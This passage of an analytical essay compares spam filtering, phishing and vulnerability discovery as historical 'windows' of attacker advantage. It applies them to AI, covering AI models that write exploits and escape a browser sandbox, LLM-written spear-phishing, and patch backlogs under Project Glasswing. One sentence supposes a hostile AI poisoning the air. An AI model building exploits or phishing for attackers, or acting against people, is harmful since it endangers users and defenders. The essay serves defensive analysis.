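The factor of 2 deliberately biases the filter toward letting mail through. For example, a word that appears 400 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail gets a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.005), or about 0.95. Graham kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words the filter had never seen.

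For each new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With two words, the formula is

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a message contains one word with a spam probability of 0.99 and another with 0.20. The top of the fraction is 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198, and the bottom is 0.198 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.206, so P is 0.96. The odds of spam are 99 to 1 from the first word and 1 to 4 from the second, which combine to about 25 to 1. Graham's filter treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so this message would go to the spam folder. If the second word had a probability of 0.01, the two would cancel out and P would be 0.5.

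The formula assumes that words occur independently, but they do not. Graham gives "sex" a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, which combine to 0.9997. A message with one of these words is more likely to contain the other, so the second word adds less evidence than the formula implies. The filter's probabilities are therefore too extreme, but this rarely matters because the filter only has to put each message on the correct side of the spam threshold.

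When Graham tested the filter on his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. By 2003 he reported that an improved version caught 99.5 percent of spam and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.03 percent of legitimate messages. Someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day would lose about four a week at Pantel and Lin's error rate, but only about one every two months at Graham's. But he tested it only on his own mail, which was unusually easy to sort because he wrote a lot about the programming language Lisp, a word that had never appeared in the spam he received.

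A learning filter also adapts. A spammer who misspells a word to get past a fixed rule gives it a better clue, since real correspondents almost never use that spelling. Spammers also added passages of ordinary prose or put the sales pitch in an image that the filter could not read. Storm sent its machines templates and lists of alternative words, so that no two messages were the same.

Graham predicted that if filters became good enough, "the spammers will actually stop sending it," because, by the calculation above, the response rate would be too low to cover their costs. But spam's share of email doubled over the next few years. Graham had assumed that spammers had real costs, and botnets kept those costs close to zero. Good filters also took years to reach everyone, so a sales pitch could still work in some inboxes.

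### Large providers and sender authentication

Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter that learned from a "delete as spam" button. Large mail providers adopted the button but pooled their users' reports. When Google opened Gmail in April 2004, a report from one user could protect all the others. If a spammer sends the same advertisement to 10 million of a provider's users, and one reader in 1,000 reports it, the provider has 100 reports after the first 100,000 readers and can move the remaining copies to the spam folder.

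The experiment with Storm included test accounts at the three largest free email providers. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 14,600 into the inbox and Yahoo about one in 58,000, while Hotmail let through none. These results cover one campaign over a few weeks, and Kanich and colleagues warn against using them to rank the providers. Still, most people who visited the pharmacy site must have had weaker filters than these. About 3 in every 100,000 pharmacy messages led to a visit, so if all recipients had been behind Gmail's filter, over 40 percent of the people who saw the message must have clicked on it, which isn't believable. Kanich and colleagues also found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

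This kind of defense spread faster than a Windows patch because a provider could improve the filter for all its customers on the same day, without asking them to do anything. The remaining gap in 2008 was among organizations that ran their own mail servers and had to maintain their own filters.

Providers also wanted to know who had really sent a message, because the mail protocol lets a sender put any address on the "From" line. Forgery deceived readers and sent floods of bounced messages to the people whose addresses the spammers had used. Google (2009) reports an unprecedented number of these bounce attacks in April 2008, and one of its business customers said its users were receiving an average of 100 emails a minute.

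Engineers published specifications for three checks against forgery between 2006 and 2012. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the owner's server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a published key. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these two checks to the sender address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail both.

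These checks can't detect spam, because a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate his mail. Authentication helps because it lets a provider keep a record for each domain and distrust new ones. It also makes it harder for a forger to spoil an established company's reputation.

### McColo and the banks

Filters lower f in the sender's sum. Some defenders tried to raise the spammers' costs instead by attacking their equipment.

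McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the servers that controlled several of the largest botnets. On November 11, 2008, after the Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs presented evidence about its customers, its two internet providers disconnected it. Worldwide spam fell almost immediately by between half and three quarters, depending on who measured it. Google's spam figure for the whole of 2008 was still 25 percent above 2007, and by the spring of 2009 spam was back to about its old level.

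According to Schaffhauser, MessageLabs found that after McColo was shut down, and a second host, Real Host, was shut down in August 2009, botnet operators were improving their backup systems so that they could recover in hours instead of weeks or months.

The next large drop lasted longer. Dark Reading's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* reports that spam fell from 80.2 billion messages a day to 33.5 billion around the end of December 2010, when Rustock, the largest spam botnet, and two others went quiet. The closure of Spamit, a program that paid spammers commissions on pharmacy sales, was part of the reason. In January 2011 spam volume was 65.9 percent lower than a year earlier, but spam's share of email had fallen only from 83.9 to 78.6 percent. Both figures can be right only if legitimate mail also fell by about half, so they probably come from different samples.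 That March, Microsoft obtained a court order and seized Rustock's control servers.

Spamit's closure drew attention to the money behind spam. Kirill Levchenko, who had worked on the Storm experiment, and his colleagues traced it in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They visited the sites advertised in three months of spam, placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and recorded which bank took each payment. Three banks handled the payments for about 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Spammers could replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank willing to process such payments took much longer.

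*Priceless* (2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked at what happened when brand and copyright owners complained to the card networks. The networks could fine the sellers' banks, the banks closed the accounts, and several of the sales programs struggled or shut down. Losing card payments cuts m, the profit per sale, to nearly zero however many messages get through. This approach works only on spammers who sell something and need ordinary card payments.

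### Spam sent and spam seen

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that "two years from now, spam will be solved." He hoped to make sending email slower or more expensive, for instance by having the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message or by charging the sender a fee if the recipient didn't want it. Neither idea came into wide use. Spam rose from about 72 percent of email in 2004 to 86.2 percent in 2006.

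Gates's forecast was more accurate about the spam people would see. In July 2010, one month before the peak, Quarterman (2010) wrote in *Economic Incentives for Cooperation to Fight Spam* that about 90 percent of all email was spam but that Gmail and Yahoo users might not notice. None of Storm's pharmacy messages had reached the test inbox at Microsoft's Hotmail. For people with accounts at the large providers, the forecast was perhaps two to four years too early.

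Success per attempt also fell, as one would expect if defenders had caught up. In 2002 Graham put the response to spam at no more than 15 per million messages, and the Storm campaign of 2008 made about 0.08 sales per million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a response need not be a sale and Graham's figure is for the best case, but those differences alone can't explain a gap of almost 200 times.

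Spamming ordinary readers became practical between 1994 and 1996, and an accurate filter existed by 2002. By some time between 2005 and 2010, more than half of email users probably had a good filter, though nobody kept a reliable count. The window was therefore open for roughly ten to fifteen years, including at least three after Graham's article. Mail server operators still have to defend against spam, which never stopped arriving at their servers.

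### What spam cost

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. This includes firms' spending on filters and servers and the time people lost to spam they still received. They call the figure conservative, since other authors often cited $50 billion, and say the cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in filtering.

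Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so others lost about $100 for every dollar they earned. The true ratio must be higher, because the cost figure covers only the United States. Spread over MessageLabs's 107 billion messages a day, the revenue comes to about $5 per million messages, which fits the $7.86 from the Storm experiment. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Rao and Reiley relied on research by people who had infiltrated spammers' operations.

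Much of the loss was recipients' time, a little from each person. Graham calculated that a million recipients who each spend one second deleting a message lose about five weeks of work between them, though at 40 hours a week the total is nearly seven. Storm's owners earned about four dollars per million messages.

Filters also did harm by blocking legitimate mail. Techdirt's *What's The Cost Of Spam False Positives?* (2003) reports a research firm's estimate that this cost businesses $3.5 billion, mostly in time that employees spent looking for lost messages. Techdirt doubted the number and suspected that email marketers had an interest in it. Nobody seems to have measured the value of the messages that recipients never found, which does not appear in company accounts. Techdirt also pointed out that people without a filter overlook real messages among the spam. In a 2003 Pew Research Center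 survey, a quarter of American email users said that spam had led them to use email less.

Costs still favored spammers after filters had contained spam. Defenders spent billions of dollars a year to block spam from an industry that earned millions. They could sustain this because the expense was spread over hundreds of millions of users, and because even the cheapest spam becomes unprofitable when almost nobody sees it.

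### Spam after language models

According to *Spam and phishing in 2025*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, spam made up 44.99 percent of the world's email that year, or about 0.8 spam messages for each legitimate one. Kaspersky's annual figures have stayed between about 45 and 49 percent since 2021. MessageLabs put the share at 89.1 percent in 2010, but it measured a different set of customers, so the size of the fall is approximate. Some of the fall comes from growth in receipts, newsletters and account notices, which count as legitimate mail.

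Spammers used to need some effort to write fluent, varied text, but with language models they need almost none. Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere worked with the security company Barracuda to estimate how much spam contains machine-written text. They trained software to detect it and measured its error rate on mail from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By April 2025, the software classified 51 percent of the spam in Barracuda's data as machine-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and the data covers only mail sent to one company's customers. The machine-written messages had fewer errors and a more formal tone than the others, but were no more urgent.

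If half of all spam is now machine-written and spam's share of email has barely changed, writing was probably never the spammers' main constraint. Storm's templates already gave each message its own wording in 2008. Better prose removes the clumsy English that once helped readers recognize a fraud, but it does not hide the sender's domain, the link, or the fact that the same campaign is reaching a million other people.

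The largest providers now regulate those same features. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer one-click unsubscribing, and keep complaints below 3 per 1,000 messages. Google applies the rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, and Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mail service in 2025. By Google's own count, the number of unauthenticated messages to Gmail fell by 65 percent, or 265 billion over the year. Some of that drop must reflect honest companies setting up their mail properly. SPF had existed for almost two decades by then, and many companies adopted it fully only when they would otherwise have lost access to Gmail.

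### Phishing

Phishing is sending a message disguised as one from someone the reader trusts, in order to steal a password or money. Filters stop much of it, but the losses have remained large. In 2025, Kaspersky's software blocked 554 million attempts by people or their devices to open phishing links that had already reached them by email or other routes. Kaspersky (2026) also counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments, 15 percent more than the year before.

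The difference starts with how much the sender can afford to spend on each message. In 2024 the FBI received about 21,400 complaints of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. The reported losses were $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. Suppose a thief keeps $50,000 from each success and succeeds once in 5,000 messages. He can afford $10 per message, about 2.5 million times what Storm's owners could. A filter that cuts delivery tenfold would leave him with $1 per message, still plenty to research and write each one individually.

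A thief who poses as a supplier also does not need to send many messages. Pooled reports work when thousands of people receive similar messages, but a request to one accountant may have no copies. If the thief writes from the supplier's hijacked account, the message passes every authentication check because it does come from the supplier's server. He can also register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter.

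Graham argued that statistical filters would work because spam is mostly sales pitches, and a spammer who had to make his mail look like the reader's ordinary mail could not make his pitch. This argument does not hold for phishing that imitates ordinary mail, such as a false invoice or a notice about an expired password. Such mail works better the more closely it resembles the real thing. Filters have a better chance against phishing that resembles advertising, such as the fake streaming sites that Kaspersky found offering films before their release.

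Payment blocking is also less useful because the victim sends the money himself, often by bank transfer, and the thief needs the receiving account for only a few hours.

Language models help senders of targeted phishing more than senders of ordinary spam, because they reduce the time needed to research and write to each person. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 101 volunteers. An automated system searched for public information about each person and wrote a message based on it. Of those who received these messages, 54 percent clicked on the link, compared with 12 percent for a generic phishing email. Messages by human experts also got 54 percent, but the automated system needed almost none of the time that the experts spent on each target. However, the volunteers had agreed to take part in a study, and a click is only the first step in a theft.

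## Arguments from these episodes to AI, 2018 to 2026

Writers on AI often use earlier windows to predict how AI will affect the offense-defense balance. In 2018 the security expert Bruce Schneier suggested that AI might end attackers' long-standing advantage on the internet. Others expect AI to increase that advantage faster than defenders can respond. Optimists tend to cite tools that helped attackers at first but helped defenders more in the end, while pessimists cite missiles and some diseases, against which there is still no good defense.

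### The example of fuzzers

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge amounts of random input and watches for crashes, which often reveal flaws an attacker could use. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin began testing Unix programs this way in 1988, the year of the Morris worm, and made between a quarter and a third of them crash or hang. One flaw they found came from the same careless way of reading text that had let the worm in through the finger service.

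Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, compare AI models with fuzzers in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which describes a model that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. They write that when people first ran fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would find flaws faster, and that attackers did. Defenders now depend on fuzzers to keep important software safe. They expect language models to follow the same course "eventually", after a difficult period in which attackers may be ahead.

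Fuzzers have helped defenders. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously tests widely used open-source programs, had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 2023, by Google's count. But the service began only in December 2016, 28 years after Miller's first tests. Google started it partly because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. The flaw had been in released versions for two years before anyone reported it in 2014, and fuzzing could have found it. Large companies were fuzzing their own products years earlier, but the volunteers who maintained widely used free software often were not. How much harm attackers did with fuzzers in the meantime is unknown, because they rarely explain how they found a flaw.

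The comparison also leaves out the work of writing exploits. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person must still turn it into an exploit, which can take weeks. Mythos Preview often does both. Fuzzers also missed many flaws, so defenders enter the new period with those flaws still in their software. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010.

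Carlini and colleagues also write that the last twenty years have been "relatively stable" and that today's attacks have the same shape as those of 2006. Criminals do still use unpatched flaws, stolen passwords and deceptive email, and WannaCry in 2017 spread much as Blaster had in 2003. But whether the period was stable depends on what one measures, and losses were not stable. The FBI's complaint center counted about $198 million in internet crime losses in 2006 and $16.6 billion in 2024, more than 80 times as much. The two totals are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers only cases that the center passed on to the police, and because far more money now moves online. Even so, the increase suggests that defenders did not have the problem under control.

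### Tabarrok and O'Keefe

In 2023 the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much, even when technology changes enormously. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. By his figures, American military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year between 1980 and 2020, nearly a fivefold increase, which he thinks roughly matches the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a million-fold with no visible rise in biological attacks. His longest series, the death rate in war from 1400 to 2013, swings widely but has no long-run trend, and the rate was about as high in 1640 as in 1940.

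Tabarrok suggests that the balance between offense and defense is stable because attackers must also defend themselves. An invader must hold the land he takes, and a hacker must protect his own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also puts the attacker in more danger. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to upset the balance.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on law and AI, replied in 2024 that deaths in war are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. In the First World War the defense was strong, and the fighting lasted for years and killed millions. Changes in territory would be closer to what the theory is about, and he sees a clear trend in them, since Russia, Canada, China and the United States together now hold about 30 percent of the world's land. He also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier over time, but gave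 this less weight after a reader analyzed the same data.

O'Keefe's more important reply is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Conquered peoples were not helped when their conquerors later had to defend themselves against someone else. He also doubts that AI systems hostile to people would face the dangers that restrain human attackers. A machine that no longer needed human workers could poison the air without harming itself.

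The history of bombing supports O'Keefe on the first point. Over Germany, the advantage shifted between attackers and defenders several times between 1943 and 1945, and tens of thousands of people died in a few nights while the attackers had it. Tabarrok's death rate hides such changes because it is averaged over years and drawn on a logarithmic scale. It moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year, which with today's population would be 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year.

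Steady losses can also hide a change in the offense-defense balance because people adjust what they put at risk. If strangers could easily read credit card numbers sent over the internet, few people would shop online, so both the losses and the online economy would be small. Defenders may also spend more to keep losses level, as companies did with spam filters, which cost them billions of dollars a year.

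Tabarrok's argument is better as a caution against predicting that a cheap new technology will put disaster within anyone's reach. Such predictions have been common and usually wrong, as the British forecasts of the 1930s were. But his data cannot rule out a window of a few years, and a great deal of harm can happen in that time.

### Choosing the examples

Bombers, worms and spam are a biased sample. Historians like windows that closed because these make a complete story, but a collection of closed windows suggests that all windows close, whatever the true share is. It also makes windows look short, because it leaves out those still open. Worms threatened ordinary home computers for at least sixteen years, and spam troubled ordinary readers for ten to fifteen. But the window that the V-2 opened in 1944 for long-range missiles has lasted 82 years, and phishing has paid criminals for about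 thirty.

The sample is still useful for learning how windows close when they do. In all three episodes, getting a remedy to the people who needed it took longer than inventing it. Selection is unlikely to have produced that pattern, because the windows that stayed open would probably show longer delays. But the three episodes provide almost no evidence about how likely the next window is to close.

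Survivorship bias makes the record look even better, because nobody would be left to study it if civilization had been destroyed. If new weapons had brought a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization in every century, the chance of surviving the six centuries in Tabarrok's series would still be 53 percent. A record like ours is therefore about half as likely under that danger as under no danger, which makes it weak evidence for safety.

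This bias matters little for worms and spam, because their victims survived to report their losses. It matters most for catastrophes that kill nearly everyone, the kind O'Keefe and others fear from AI, so the history of spam filters is no reason to worry less about them.

### Investment that helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe rely less on past cases. They ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more, and they treat a better tool for finding flaws as extra investment by everyone who has it. In their model, a defender's software contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender independently finds D and patches them, and neither can find more than N. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

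$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

If an attacker and a defender each find 100 of 1,000 vulnerabilities, the attacker has 90 zero-days. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250, but the number falls back to 90 if each finds 900, and to zero if each finds all 1,000. When both sides have found few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so more effort by both gives the attacker more to use, but once the defender has found nearly all of them, most of the flaws the attacker finds have already been patched.

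Their ratio of defender effort to attacker effort gives the same result. When the defender has found 500 of the 1,000 flaws, an attacker needs two discoveries on average to get one usable zero-day, so the defender has worked 250 times as hard. When the defender has found 900, the attacker needs ten discoveries, and the ratio falls to 90.

Armies can show the same pattern. In 1944 the Germans had to spread their troops along the French coast because they didn't know where the Allies would land. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every likely beach, since only so many troops can fight effectively on one beach.

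Defenders catch up only if there is a limit to what they have to cover. Missile defense probably has no such limit, because some interceptors miss and there isn't room in the sky for a solid wall of them. If the United States had 440 interceptors instead of 44 and faced 110 warheads instead of 11, it could still fire only four at each warhead, and the average number getting through would rise from about 0.45 to 4.5. In missile defense, more investment by both sides always helps the attacker.

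In their model of zero-days, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones during the search. They point out that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. If both sides found exactly the same 500 flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days. They therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

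### A pool of 1,000 flaws

In practice, a search slows down as it goes on because the searchers keep finding flaws they already know. The following illustration, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, accounts for this. Each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is its effort so far. The attacker alone then knows 1,000 × (1 − e^(−x)) × e^(−x) flaws. The last column shows how many flaws the attacker can use against the average user if 10 percent of users never install patches.

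| Effort on each side (x) | Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has | Usable against the average user if 10% never patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 | 86 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 393 | 239 | 254 |
| 0.69 | 500 | 250 | 275 |
| 1 | 632 | 233 | 273 |
| 2 | 865 | 117 | 192 |
| 3 | 950 | 47 | 138 |
| 5 | 993 | 7 | 105 |

The attacker does best at x = 0.69, when each side has found half of the flaws and he knows 250 that the defender doesn't. By x = 3, that number has fallen to 47.

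Software's position along this table before AI depends on how often two people find the same flaw. To measure this, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, studied a private group's collection of zero-days. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that a zero-day in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public, and that someone else found about 5.7 percent of them in a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the figure for the first ninety days at under 1 percent.

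If defenders find 5.7 percent of the flaws in a year, that year adds only about 0.06 to x. A tool that made both sides ten times as productive would then bring them to the worst point in the table after about 14 months, and to x = 3 after about five years. These estimates are very rough. According to Lawfare, the collection is small and may be unusual. The two RAND figures also fit together poorly, since a steady 5.7 percent a year would make the average flaw last about 17 years. Herr and Ablon note that the rediscovery rate depends heavily on the length of the period studied.

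The estimate also assumes that nobody has searched the software before. Suppose instead that programmers add 100 flaws a year and that each side has long been finding a tenth of the remaining flaws per year. At any time, the attacker then has about 500 flaws that the defender hasn't found. If both sides become ten times as fast, that stock shrinks toward 50 without rising first. If only the attacker does, it grows toward 900. In this version, the outcome depends mostly on who gets the tool first, which is an argument for giving defenders a head start.

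### Defenders who do not patch

Both versions assume that defenders install the patches. In the table, 10 percent of users don't. At x = 3 the attacker can use 47 flaws against a user who patches and all 950 he has found against one who doesn't, for an average of 138 per user. The average can't fall below 100 however long the defenders search, because users who don't patch remain exposed to every flaw the attacker has found.

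Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the usual debate overlooks organizations that invest little in security. Predictions that defenders will eventually benefit from investment assume that they invest. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security during the past year.

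Neglecting security may even have been sensible for a small firm with little to steal, since a skilled attacker's time was expensive and the firm could expect criminals to ignore it. If AI cuts the cost of an attack from $5,000 to $50, a firm that would yield $500 on average becomes worth attacking, by the same calculation that spammers make. Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to invest more in security only after suffering serious damage. The Code Red survey of 2001 suggests they are right, since many owners installed the patch only after the worm had returned.

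However, businesses without a patching policy may still receive automatic updates, as home users of Windows did after 2004, and a cloud provider may maintain much of their software. The length of their window then depends mostly on a few large suppliers. The window will be longest for organizations that run old software themselves.

### Speed

Earlier remedies took time to spread. The Windows firewall took four or five years. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview regularly wrote working exploits in a test where the previous model, only months old, had almost always failed. If attackers get a better tool every few months, a defense that needs four years to spread will always be out of date.

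But defenders don't have to match every improvement. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) examines a network in which an intruder must get past several defenses before anyone catches him. An invented example shows why the number of attacks may matter less than expected. If an intruder has an even chance of getting past each of ten defenses, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If automation then multiplies attempts by 1,000, ten more defenses of the same quality bring break-ins back to their earlier number. This works only if the defenses fail independently, and a single stolen administrator's password can open all of them, as happened to NotPetya's victims.

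Speed is more dangerous. If intruders double their speed relative to the people trying to catch them, their chance of getting past each defense rises from one half to two thirds. About one attempt in 58 then gets past ten defenses, and the defender needs about 17 defenses to restore the old rate. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* finds it hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Intruders often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, while defenders can slow everyone down by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

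Arguments like these can favor either side, depending on which part of an attack they describe. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage in cyberspace and nine to expect defenders to. One reason favoring attackers is that they need to succeed only once, and one favoring defenders is that attackers must get past all of the defenses. Both are true of the same network, since attackers can choose their way in but then meet one obstacle after another. The paper concludes that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, with no single answer for cyberspace as a whole.

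### Missiles and diseases

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI will often favor attackers. Its historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and never came close to producing an impenetrable shield. The paper concludes that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists instead of trusting defenders to keep up.

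Pessimists cite nuclear missiles, where the window of offense dominance never closed, while optimists cite windows that did close. The examples differ mainly in how much harm one successful attack does. Dowding's air defenses could succeed even if most bombers got through, but a missile shield has to stop almost every warhead. Most computer crime is more like bombing, since criminals attack repeatedly, each success does limited damage, and the victims can usually recover. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for months would be more like a missile strike.

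Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger argument about power and water systems, which may run software with known flaws for years or decades. Operators can't easily stop these systems to install a patch, and sometimes the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Slow patching also kept older worms alive, but the lag is worse in these systems. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that frequently updated programs such as Chrome are better off.

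Diseases are different again because bodies can't be updated like software. A software company can copy a patch to a billion machines at almost no cost, and a machine that fails can restart from a backup. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19. The first regulator approved a fully tested vaccine that December, but it took about another year for half of the world's people to receive a dose. Vaccine developers had never worked so fast, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

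Better AI may not remove the asymmetry. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a highly capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In software, by contrast, a tool that can find a flaw can often help repair it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave the overall question open but cite a study that found that biology favors offense and suggested that AI might increase that advantage. The history of worms and spam is therefore a poor guide to engineered diseases, even if it turns out to be a good guide to software.

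### Defense as a policy

If AI opens a window of offense dominance, one response is to develop defensive technology faster. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this "defensive acceleration". In 2026 an essay on the blog The Course Correct criticized what it called the naive version, the belief that better defensive technology will be enough. It warned of a "cult of the defensive", a reference to the "cult of the offensive", the faith in attack that many European generals held before 1914.

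The essay agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe that there are many offense-defense balances, but mainly objects that improving one can make another worse. In its example, Countryland must spend three times as much to invade Nationplace as Nationplace spends to stop it, but Nationplace can invade Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend on defense. The product of the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, is 1/2, so the conflict as a whole favors attacking. Countryland is bad at attacking but worse at defending, so even it may be tempted to strike first.

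Countryland then builds walls along its borders, which raise the second ratio to 1 and the product to 3, so both countries prefer to defend. But a third country, Stateground, has biological weapons that it never used because the disease would have spread back across the border. The walls now protect Stateground from the disease, so Countryland is in more danger than before.

The example is artificial, since walls rarely stop diseases and multiplying two ratios is only one way to describe a conflict. But attackers move to whatever the defense leaves uncovered. German bombers began attacking at night after British defenses forced them to stop bombing by day, and people hijacking computers switched to email and USB drives after Microsoft turned on its firewall. Both defenses were still worth having, because attackers had to fall back on a less effective method.

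The essay's warning is more persuasive for rival states than for criminals. A government that hears its neighbor has an excellent missile defense may fear that the neighbor is preparing to attack, but Microsoft's firewall gave nobody reason to fear that home computer users would become aggressive. The Belfer Center brief also recommends judging each kind of operation separately. By that standard, the bomber, the worm and the spam message are each a useful comparison for some uses of AI and a misleading one for others.

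## Software flaws found by AI, compared with the earlier episodes, 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2026, AI models were much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. In March, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. The exploits it wrote were crude and worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser.

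On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues tested it on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way 29 more times. The test again left out the sandbox, so these exploits would not have been enough to break into a real browser, but the comparison is fair because both models had the same advantage. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an exploit that also escaped the sandbox.

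The work was cheap and needed little skill. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. A search of the operating system OpenBSD took 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

The attack was practical by April 7, 2026, at least for people who had the model. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group, so the attack becomes practical for criminals only when they get something equivalent.

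Microsoft had usually published a patch before a worm appeared. The patch for the flaw Slammer exploited, for example, was six months old. A flaw that AI has just discovered has no patch yet, so the window also includes the time it takes to write one.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on the same day as its model Mythos Preview. It gave the model to companies and open-source developers whose software many others depend on, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The MIT team that took apart the Morris worm in 1988 had tried something similar by keeping its reconstructed source code private, but Anthropic also gave defenders a tool they could use.

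According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

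These companies were searching and repairing their own software. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, had more trouble. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094, or 62 percent of those checked, were high or critical.

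By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them.

Anthropic also says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with 75 patches for 530 reports unless Anthropic had sent most of the reports in the previous few days. The average probably covers only flaws that already have a patch, which are the ones maintainers fixed quickly, so it will rise as the slower fixes are finished.

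### Reported and patched

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May 22 figures into a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November 2 figures come from Anthropic (2026). Both rows cover flaws of every severity.

| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Projects | Patched | Share patched | Reported but not patched |
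|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Although the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, the backlog would take almost four years to clear even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

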